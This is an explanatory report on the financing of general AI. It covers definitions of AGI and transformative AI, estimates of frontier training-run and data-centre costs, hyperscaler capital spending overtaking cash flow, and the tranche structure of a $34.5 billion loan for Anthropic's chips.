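# Who Pays for General AI, and How Investment Incentives Affect When It Arrives

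## What does it mean to fund general AI, and why might money decide when it arrives?

General AI, which much of the literature calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do for pay. The companies trying to build it train their models in data centres full of specialised chips. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, about 17 times as much as two years earlier. Customers, shareholders and lenders pay for this computing power. More computing power has so far gone together with more capable models, so some of the best-known forecasts of general AI start from hardware. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt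 and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of forecasting models that derive a date from trends in processing power, hardware investment and training computation. If these forecasting models are even roughly right, the date depends partly on how much money people are willing to commit.

### General AI and transformative AI

"Nearly all" is a stricter test than some companies use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues at the policy research organisation RAND adopt a similar definition and list several others. One requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, while another requires only that it automate nearly all AI research.

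Whether general AI is still in the future depends partly on how it is defined. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the company's new model GPT-6 Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Researchers have no generally accepted test either. A month later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put the date at 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The three may disagree about the technology, or they may only be using different thresholds.

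Transformative AI is a term about effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, coined it for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, to mean AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed version of the definition lets AI qualify in any of three ways:

- it could do, unaided, everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition;
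- it could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016;
- it could itself be the technology that drives the transition, for instance in surveillance or weapons.

The bar for transformative AI is very high. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

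Either kind of AI could come first. Transformative AI could arrive without general AI if a system excelled in only a few very important fields. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. An expert survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), likewise counted a collection of narrow systems as transformative if together they replaced people in at least half of economically useful work.

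General AI could also exist for years before it transformed anything. For this reason, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets a somewhat higher bar for transformative AI than for AGI, requiring that the technology also have wide economic use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; it enters widely used products; and it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or security. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. That precedent may be a poor guide, because software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months). Still, in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both forecasts predate today's models, and some of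 the gap comes from the wording of the questions, but many respondents evidently expected a long delay between ability and use.

That delay matters to investors because developers pay for chips years before anyone knows what the resulting model can do, and they earn nothing from customers for a capability that stays inside the laboratory.

### What the money buys

Most of the money goes to compute, meaning the work that AI chips do or the stock of chips available to do it. A lab uses compute for experiments, final training runs and serving customers. Experiments include trial runs at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training whole models that the lab never releases. The final training run is the single large computation that produces a named model. Serving customers, which engineers call inference, means running the finished model each time somebody uses it.

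The final training run takes a small part of the research compute budget, though it attracts most of the attention. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. The final runs' share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024 and, over slightly later periods, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. Three companies are a small sample, and the MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model. But the companies differ in size, country and business, and at each of them exploration cost several times as much as the final runs. A price quoted for "training a model" may therefore leave out most of what the company spent on learning how to train it.

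The same chips can do all three jobs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. When customer demand grows faster than a lab's supply of chips, the lab has to turn some customers away or take chips from its researchers. Some spending on AI chips also goes to companies that aren't trying to build general AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier labs with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. (Frontier labs train models at or near the best current capability.) Much of the rest likely went to smaller developers and to jobs such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Headline totals for "AI investment" therefore overstate how much money could plausibly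 affect when general AI arrives.

### The loop from money to capability and back

Money buys compute, which, together with better methods, makes models more capable. More capable models bring in revenue, and that revenue, along with the expectation of more, brings in further money. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, describes the company in similar terms. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) writes that better models make better products, which create more demand and use, and that these help the company improve its models. Friar had earlier spoken, in Business Chief's *Open AI CFO*, of a model in which "revenue, reinvestment and capability advance together". An executive who has to raise money has an incentive to present spending as paying for itself, so each step in this cycle needs its own evidence.

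For the link between money and compute the evidence is good. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows the compute behind frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training grew 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.49 times as much performance each year since 2023. The periods differ, but the figures fit together:

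growth in compute ≈ growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar ≈ 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

If spending had stayed level, better chips alone would have given a lab about 49% more training compute each year, instead of the 400% more it actually got. This difference is the simplest reason to think money might decide when general AI arrives, though it doesn't measure how much capability the extra compute added.

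Investment in AI can exceed revenue for a while if lenders expect revenue to grow. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was then under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of loans connected with the plan, and found that lenders had arranged much of this money before Anthropic's revenue jumped. By May 2026 annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, so the lenders' confidence looks well placed so far.

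### Where the loop can break

Money takes years to turn into compute. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and GIS Reports' *The trillion-dollar question for AI business models* describes queues of up to seven years to connect new power plants to the grid in some regions. The supply of chips may become a tighter limit. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently expanded faster than the industry as a whole, partly by taking a larger share of existing chips. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading labs together hold a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the world makes chips.

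Adding compute may also stop making models more capable. Hassabis names continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, and larger training runs may or may not solve them. If they don't, a lab could have enough paying customers to keep its data centres full and still get no closer to general AI.

To turn capability into revenue, labs need computing capacity, which they often have to buy before they know what demand will be, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains. Buying too much shrinks their margins, while buying too little leads to usage limits and outages that send customers to a competitor. Each new customer also adds to the cost of service, so revenue can grow quickly while profits remain poor.

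Finally, the people with the money may lose patience. The hyperscalers are the few companies that own the largest data centres: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that their combined capital expenditure, which is spending on lasting assets such as chips and buildings, would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. A company past that point must use its savings or ask outsiders for money, who can refuse. Sarma and colleagues list tighter credit among the events that could cause another "AI winter", alongside a technical plateau, shortages of compute, a public backlash and regulation.

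A break in the loop would slow progress but might not stop it. Epoch AI notes that the stock of chips would still grow for years if spending stayed level. The chips would also improve, and researchers could train new models on the compute they had.

### Cash, shares and loans

How long a company can go without producing returns depends on the form of its funding. A company that spends its own cash, earned by its existing business or saved from earlier years, doesn't need outsiders to agree. Equity is money that investors provide in return for part-ownership. They have no right to repayment and can lose everything, but their possible gain has no upper limit, so they can reasonably back a small chance of an enormous return. A company that borrows must repay the debt with interest on agreed dates whether or not its models succeed. If it fails, lenders have a claim on what is left before shareholders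 do, but they earn nothing extra if it succeeds beyond expectation. In the $34.5 billion loan that paid for Anthropic's chips, the lenders who took the most risk receive 8.5% a year, and would receive the same rate if Anthropic built general AI. Lenders therefore look for dependable payments and for collateral, meaning assets they can take and sell if the payments stop.

### Three questions, and where people start

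Arguments about funding often mix three separate questions: whether the money exists, whether anyone who controls it has a reason to spend it on general AI, and whether spending it would bring general AI sooner.

Anthropic's loans show how different the answers to these questions can be. The loans are strong evidence that money is available, at least to a lab with fast-growing sales. But the lenders supplied it in return for a stream of lease payments, and they need not have considered general AI at all. Whether the loans make general AI arrive sooner depends on how many of the chips go to research and how much that research achieves, which the lenders had no need to ask about. Conversely, a firm could have the cash and be sure that more spending would speed up progress, yet still hold back because it expected competitors to copy the result.

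Sources disagree about whether private capital will suffice. Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute, provided that established suppliers agree to bear part of the risk. An article in The Information argues that capital, not compute, is becoming the main bottleneck, and that the total bill could approach $7 trillion by 2030. The article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which have to finance AI chips before renting them out. Both accounts could be accurate, since a leading lab with a rich supplier behind it may borrow easily in a market where others cannot.

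Others think that only governments could pay in the end. *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025), which sets out a framework for who might bear the cost of training, reports that some people look to governments to coordinate national and global resources, while others expect private firms to manage. The argument for governments is that if training costs keep multiplying, they must eventually exceed what any company can pay. But they would exceed what governments can pay soon afterwards. Capital expenditure on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output, and Epoch AI calculates that once the leading labs have absorbed the spare chips, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require this spending to more than double every year. Five doublings would take it to around 30% of today's world output. No government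 could sustain that unless AI had already begun to speed up the economy, in which case private investors would probably be willing to pay as well.

A third view is that something other than money limits progress toward general AI. Some point to power lines, permits and chip factories, which take time whatever the budget. Others think the limit is ideas, which a small lab with talented researchers might find first. Companies with little compute, including the Chinese lab DeepSeek, have found important ways to make AI methods more efficient. But researchers still have to test whether a promising idea works at scale. Epoch AI observes that such tests often take a great deal of compute, which is why labs spend most of their compute on experiments.

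## How much does frontier training cost, and how fast is the bill growing?

AI companies rarely publish what a model cost to train, so most figures are outsiders' estimates. Researchers work out how many chips a training run used and for how long, then convert those chip-hours into money. The estimate for the same run can be $40 million or $800 million, depending on which costs the conversion includes.

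### Turning chip-hours into dollars

A lab that buys chips for a training run can use them afterwards to train its next model or serve customers, so charging the whole purchase price to one run would overstate that run's cost. The usual remedy is to amortise the price, which means dividing it among the chips' uses in proportion to the share of the chips' life each one takes up.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, applied this method to models going back to 2015. They assumed that chips lose value mainly because newer chips do more per dollar. At the rate of improvement they used, a chip is worth about 72% of its price after a year. The charge to a training run is then roughly:

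amortised hardware cost ≈ value of the hardware when training starts × length of the run in years × 0.32

When a training run begins, its hardware is losing value at a yearly rate of 0.32. A lab that trains for three months on 20,000 chips, each worth $30,000 including its share of the servers and cabling, uses $600 million of hardware. The run's hardware cost is only $600 million × 0.25 years × 0.32, or $48 million.

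Networking equipment, which lets thousands of chips work as one machine, adds about 23% to the price of the servers. Energy is a further cost, equal to the power the chips actually draw, plus an allowance for cooling and power distribution, multiplied by the hours they run and the price of electricity. Across the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, AI chips made up 44% of the combined hardware and energy cost, the rest of the server 29%, networking 17% and energy about 10%.

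Staff costs are harder to estimate, and Cottier and colleagues did so for only four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. They took the contributors named in each model's paper, estimated how much of their time the project took, and applied pay data from two salary websites. Research staff accounted for between 29% and 49% of the total development cost, including stock as well as salaries. This is the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody outside these companies knows how much time each contributor gave, and stock in a young private company has no clear price.

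A simpler way to estimate the cost is to multiply the chip-hours by the price of renting a chip from a cloud provider. This requires much less information, but it gives results about twice as high on average, because most large developers own their chips or have private deals below the public price.

### How fast the cost of a training run has grown

Cottier and colleagues looked at 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. The amortised cost of the hardware and energy used to train them grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs based on rental prices grew almost as fast, at 2.5-fold a year, so the trend doesn't depend much on the method, even though the cost of any single model does. The trend depends more on which models are included. Google doesn't sell its own AI chips, so the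 researchers had to guess what they cost, and leaving out the models trained on them raised the growth rate to about 2.9-fold a year.

The most expensive model in the study was GPT-4, released in March 2023, which cost $40 million to train. If the trend continued from there, a training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

That study is now out of date. In the newer figures given earlier, from Epoch AI's dashboard, training compute grows fivefold a year and its cost grows 3.5-fold. Over four years, the older study's rate of 2.4-fold a year would multiply the cost by 33, and the newer rate would multiply it by 150. The higher rate doesn't prove that growth sped up, because Epoch AI's compute trend follows the five largest language models at any time since 2020, while the older study covered every kind of AI and began in a period when the largest systems included game-playing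 ones such as AlphaZero.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, provides a rough check on these growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values imply a cost of $130 million, the high values $1.2 billion, and the middle of the ranges roughly $400 million. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4 would have put the cost at about $440 million at rental prices, and growth of 3.5-fold at about $920 million. The older trend of 2.4-fold growth therefore seems to have held until then, though one model with such a wide range of estimates isn't enough to confirm it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expected faster growth. Cottier and colleagues cite his forecast that a single run would cost close to $1 billion in 2024.

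### The final run and the research behind it

All these growth rates are for final training runs, which made up between 9.6% (OpenAI) and 22.6% (MiniMax) of research compute in the earlier comparison. Each share is an estimate for final runs divided by a better-known total for research compute.

Denain and Wu took the two Chinese companies' total spending on research compute from the documents each company filed before listing its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million in a year and Z.ai $216 million. OpenAI's 2024 total, about $5 billion, is less certain because it rests on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors, which included projections for the last quarter. The reports also described $1 billion of research compute as spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two years.

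Denain and Wu then estimated the cost of the final runs model by model:

cost of a run ≈ arithmetic operations performed ÷ operations per chip-hour × price per chip-hour

They assumed that chips reach 15% to 35% of their top speed in the main phase of training, and that an hour on one chip costs between $1.50 and $3. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from these ranges. Because a lab pays for research some months before it releases the result, they matched each period of spending to the models released one quarter later. They estimated that the final training runs cost about $480 million for OpenAI, $32 million for MiniMax and $27 million for Z.ai.

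MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% without its Hailuo video models, whose training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The 12.2% is probably too low, because it leaves out the cost of training the video models but still includes the research behind them in the total. These are also shares of spending, and shares of computation would be different because experiments leave chips idle more often than a well-prepared final run does, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations.

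In 2024, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the compute of the final run by 1.2 to 4 to allow for experiments and failed attempts. At the three companies, total research compute cost 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs. Some of the difference arises because the newer totals include basic research and models that were never released. Even so, a budget for a new frontier model based on the 2024 factor would probably be too low.

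The pattern may well last. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, a leading lab devotes about 20% of its compute to training runs, 20% to generating training data and 35% to experiments.

A single "cost to train" is therefore misleading in at least two ways. First, it depends on what is counted. GPT-4's amortised cost was $40 million, but Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware it ran on cost $800 million to buy, and neither figure includes the earlier experiments. Second, the final run can become cheaper while total development spending rises. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Judged by its final run, frontier AI became cheaper in 2025, even though OpenAI's spending on research and development more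 than doubled that year.

### A one-gigawatt data centre

The gap between what a training run costs and what somebody must pay before it starts is clearest for a whole data centre. Large sites are usually measured by the power they draw. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a typical site with one gigawatt of capacity for computing equipment costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Electricity accounts for most of the operating cost, at about $590 million a year under Epoch AI's assumptions about price and use.

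Suppose a lab takes over the entire site for a four-month training run, and its accountants write off the capital evenly over five years.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Capital charged to the run | $38 billion ÷ 5 years × 4/12 of a year | $2.5 billion |
| Running costs | $0.9 billion × 4/12 of a year | $0.3 billion |
| Total cost of the run | | $2.8 billion |
| Capital needed before the run can start | | $38 billion |

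The run costs $2.8 billion, but it can't begin until someone has raised more than 13 times that amount for the site. If the lab rents the site, its landlord has to raise the money. Whoever pays recovers the cost only if someone has a profitable use for the site in the 56 months remaining after the run ends.

Assuming a five-year life for everything overstates the cost of the run, because buildings last longer than chips, while leaving out the return that investors expect on their $38 billion understates it. These two errors cancel out. Epoch AI's own model accounts for both and puts the full cost of the site at $8.5 billion a year, a third of which is again $2.8 billion. The estimate depends more on how long the computing equipment lasts. If it lasted three years, the annual cost would be about $13 billion and the run would cost $4.3 billion, while a seven-year life would bring the run down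 to about $2.3 billion.

Writing the capital off evenly also understates how much value chips lose early on. If new chips offer 49% more performance per dollar each year, a year-old chip should be worth about a third less than it cost. An even write-off deducts only a fifth in the first year, so a run on brand-new chips uses up more value than the table shows. The example also leaves out the cost of staff and of all the experiments before the run.

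The $38 billion figure is for a stylised American site that uses grid power and one type of Nvidia server. Epoch AI's database of individual large sites uses a typical figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware. The two estimates come from the same organisation and differ by about 16%, which is a fair indication of how precise such numbers are.

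### What Anthropic and OpenAI have spent

The labs' total compute bills are better documented than the cost of any one model, and Anthropic's figures now come from its own filings. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

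Some of the latest increase reflects higher prices. As CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports from the company's amended filing, $5 billion of the third quarter's spending went on short-term capacity, which costs much more than compute under multi-year contracts. That is about half of the quarter's bill, so Anthropic's supply of compute probably grew more slowly than its spending. (The company has also signed long-term purchase and lease commitments many times larger than its current bill.)

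It is less clear how much of this goes to training, because Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and doesn't publish a full breakdown. But it does disclose the cost of serving paying customers. From that figure, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that serving them took at most 27% of the compute bill in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier. After an allowance for free users, at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion bill went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The share spent on paying customers fell even though revenue grew 14-fold over the same year. Anthropic said that demand exceeded its supply of compute, so with more chips it would presumably have spent more on serving them.

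OpenAI's figures come from leaks, testimony and estimates. In 2024 it spent about $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on serving customers. Its cloud bill reportedly reached $16 billion in 2025, and Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Leaked accounts show that OpenAI's total costs rose from $12.48 billion in 2024 to $34 billion in 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported. The blogger Ed Zitron published the details in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, using audited documents that the Financial Times verified. Research and development cost $19.18 billion, up from $7.81 billion, but that category includes salaries as well as chips. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its long-standing cloud supplier, are a better guide to its compute spending. It paid Microsoft $10.59 billion under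 research and development and $6.05 billion under the cost of revenue, which is roughly the cost of serving customers. If these payments were mostly for compute, research took a little under two-thirds of them, compared with about half in Epoch AI's estimate for the same year. Both figures could be right, since OpenAI also had other suppliers and the payments may cover more than compute.

| Lab and period | Total compute bill | Research and training | Serving customers | Source |
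|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $7 billion | about $5 billion | about $1.8 billion | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $16 billion | not disclosed | not disclosed | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about $6.8 billion | about $4.1 billion | about $2.7 billion | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion for free users | Tom's Hardware |
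| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | not disclosed | not disclosed | Epoch AI |

The Anthropic row for 2025 rests on press reports from before the company's filing, and Epoch AI calls it somewhat speculative.

Serving customers is a large expense even for a company that spends more on research. Epoch AI estimates that from August to December 2025, OpenAI spent $4 billion on compute to run GPT-5 and the models offered alongside it. That is about eight times the cost of all OpenAI's final training runs in 2024.

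Cash burn, the figure in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), is the cash that leaves a company minus the cash that comes in. It can fall while the compute bill rises if revenue rises faster or partners pay for more of the construction.

### The price of a fully general system

Nobody knows what general AI will cost, because it is unclear how much computation it needs or how many attempts will fail first. If Brockman is right that GPT-6 Astra already qualifies, OpenAI has paid that cost. Otherwise, published figures for large training runs, large sites and company budgets give only a rough idea of the scale.

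The lowest estimates are for a final training run not much bigger than today's. The trend in Cottier and colleagues gives about $1 billion for early 2027, and the four-month run on a gigawatt site costs $2.8 billion. If final runs took the same share of research compute as they did at OpenAI in 2024, a developer doing a $2.8 billion run would spend about $29 billion on research compute in total. The up-front cost of a single site could reach $200 billion within a few years, according to an Epoch AI study described in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*.

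The highest figures count everything a leading lab plans to spend. In a presentation prepared in July 2026, OpenAI projected spending about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. In February the company had told investors to expect around $600 billion, although that figure may have covered compute alone. The $856 billion also covers serving customers, so it is closer to the cost of running the whole company than to the cost of inventing general AI.

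These figures range from about $1 billion to nearly $1 trillion, mostly because they count different things. Uncertainty about the technology would widen that range. If general AI needed a final training run 100 times as large as the one on the gigawatt site, that run would cost $280 billion with today's chips. If chips kept improving by 49% a year, the same run would cost about $38 billion five years from now.

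## Who pays now, and how is the money raised?

Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for almost all their chips and data centres with cash from their existing businesses, such as advertising at Alphabet and Meta and software at Microsoft. They use some of the chips themselves and rent others to labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay with money from customers and investors. In 2026 the hyperscalers began to spend more than their businesses brought in, and they now compete with the labs for money from investors and lenders.

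The same chip can count towards both a hyperscaler's capital expenditure and the bill of the lab that rents it, so adding the two would overstate total spending.

### Spending overtakes cash flow

Epoch AI compared the operating cash flow and capital expenditure (capex) of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, using their quarterly accounts. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, operating cash flow grew about 23% a year and capex about 70% a year. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex, and a company can use it to pay shareholders, repay debt or build up savings. If these trends continued, the five companies' combined free cash flow would reach zero around the third quarter of 2026, the crossover date mentioned earlier.

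After that the shortfall would widen quickly:

yearly growth of capex relative to operating cash flow ≈ 1.70 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.38

A year after the crossover, capex would equal 138% of operating cash flow, so the companies would have to fund 28% of capex from other sources even if they paid shareholders nothing. Epoch AI presents the crossover as a simple extrapolation because its trend lines leave out any extra cash the new data centres might earn.

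The crossover came roughly on schedule. According to the investment bank Jefferies, cited in Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill*, the combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta fell from $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Jefferies expected a deficit of $12 billion in the third quarter, but the actual deficit was about $26 billion, based on the company figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting: minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet, minus $2.1 billion at Meta and plus $18.6 billion at Microsoft. (Amazon's other published figure, minus $42.4 billion, covers twelve months.) Epoch AI's trends had put Alphabet's crossover in early 2027 and Meta's in the third quarter of that year, so both went negative early, although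 a single quarter can be unusual.

With Oracle included, the deficit for January to September was smaller, at $14 billion, compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. Operating cash flow rose 29% to $542.9 billion while capex doubled to $556.9 billion, so both grew faster than in Epoch AI's trends.

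The hyperscalers can spend this much without reporting a loss because their accounts spread the cost of a chip over its useful life. All five were still profitable, and increasingly so, when Epoch AI made its comparison. They can afford to borrow, and they now need to for the first time in this boom.

### How much are they spending?

Published totals for 2026 range from $690 billion to $957 billion. Some cover only American companies, and some include equipment on long leases that companies haven't yet paid for. The table draws on three more sources: FactSet (2026), a financial data company; Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026), which carries a Reuters analysis of analysts' forecasts; and Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, which reports research firm TrendForce's forecasts.

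| Capex | Companies counted | Period and definition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than $690 billion | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | each company's 2026 financial year, cash payments only | FactSet |
| about $730 billion | the same five | 2026, analysts' average forecast in July | Khaleej Times |
| close to $800 billion | the same five | calendar 2026, companies' own guidance, including finance leases and customer prepayments | FactSet |
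| up to $740 billion | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | 2026, after third-quarter results | Finance.ua |
| $957 billion | the five above plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | 2026 | Telecompaper |
| more than $1.5 trillion | the same nine | 2027 | Telecompaper |

All these totals leave out SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua. The 2027 figure is larger than Amazon's 2026 budget of $220 billion, the largest of the five. *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Microsoft, however, lowered its forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion.

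The totals also include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud servers, because companies don't consistently report their AI spending separately. Forecasts for 2027 deserve particular caution, because analysts raised their average forecast for the five American companies' 2026 capex from $485 billion to $730 billion between January and July of that year.

### Bonds, shares and leases

The hyperscalers first saved cash by returning less to shareholders. In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies spent $13.6 billion buying back their own shares, 83% less than a year earlier. They still paid $37 billion in dividends. Since capex alone exceeded their operating cash flow, the combined $50.6 billion had to come from savings, borrowing or the sale of new shares.

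Borrowing is the source of funding that has grown most clearly. FactSet calculates that the five companies' additional debt equalled 9% of their capital spending in the 2024 financial year and 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. Their total debt is about $700 billion. Four of the five each owe about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, or less, so they could borrow much more before rating agencies became concerned.

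Oracle's finances are much tighter. Its capex in the financial year that ended in May was $55.7 billion, or 174% of its operating cash flow, largely because it is building data centres for OpenAI. In July S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to the last grade above "speculative", the level at which many cautious investors stop lending. Demand for the stronger companies' bonds has also weakened a little. In March, investors offered to buy 3.2 times as many bonds as Amazon was selling, but only 2.5 times as many when it later sold another $25 billion.

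Companies have also started selling shares again after a long break. In June, Alphabet arranged to raise $84.75 billion, the largest such deal ever by a company already on the stock market. Only $44.75 billion was for general purposes such as AI capex, and most of the rest covers taxes on shares Alphabet gives its employees. In October, Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion, with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

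Leases are harder to see in the accounts. Another company builds a data centre, usually with loans from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly instead of buying bonds on a public market. The hyperscaler signs a long lease, and its rent repays the loans. FactSet estimates that the five companies have about $820 billion in lease-related commitments that don't yet appear as liabilities on their balance sheets. Oracle's leases run for 15 to 19 years and add up to almost three times its planned capex for the current financial year. A tenant with a long lease avoids the up-front cost but owes the rent even if its own customers leave.

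### The $34.5 billion loan for Anthropic's chips

A young lab has no advertising business to borrow against. It can still get chips on credit if lenders trust it to pay rent on them, or if a stronger company promises to cover the lenders' losses. The loan in Epoch AI's Anthropic case study relies on both. It finances more than a gigawatt of tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom.

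The arrangement works as follows:

1. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, together with Blackstone and several global banks, commit $34.5 billion to a company called AI XPV Platform.
2. AI XPV Platform draws the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks of chips arrive. It buys the racks and owns them.
3. Anthropic leases the racks for five years.
4. AI XPV Platform uses Anthropic's rent to pay interest and repay the loan.

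AI XPV Platform is a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for one transaction. It owns the chips that serve as collateral and has no other business whose failure could involve the lenders in a wider bankruptcy. Drawing the loan in stages keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment that lenders could sell. The arrangement also spares Anthropic from having to find $34.5 billion at once.

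The lenders are divided into three groups, or tranches, with different places in the queue for repayment.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Place in the queue | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | before B | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | last | no |

Broadcom has given the A1 and A2 lenders a backstop, a promise to cover part of their loss if Anthropic stops paying, but it lends none of the $30 billion itself. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds of a sale go to the A1 and A2 lenders first. If that isn't enough to repay them, Broadcom makes up the difference, reportedly up to $29 billion. The B lenders receive whatever is left after the A1 and A2 lenders are repaid.

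Suppose Anthropic defaults when AI XPV Platform still owes $25 billion to the A1 and A2 lenders and $4 billion to the B lenders. If the racks sell for $15 billion, Broadcom pays $10 billion and the B lenders recover nothing. If the racks sell for $27 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the B lenders recover $2 billion, half of what they are owed. The B lenders' repayment therefore depends on Anthropic's rent and, if Anthropic defaults, on the resale price of used TPUs.

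### What the difference in interest rates means

The B lenders receive 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, a difference that would come to $660 million a year on the $24 billion A2 tranche. The A2 lenders have Broadcom's backstop, but they are also repaid before the B lenders, so Epoch AI treats 2.75 points as an upper bound on what the backstop is worth to them.

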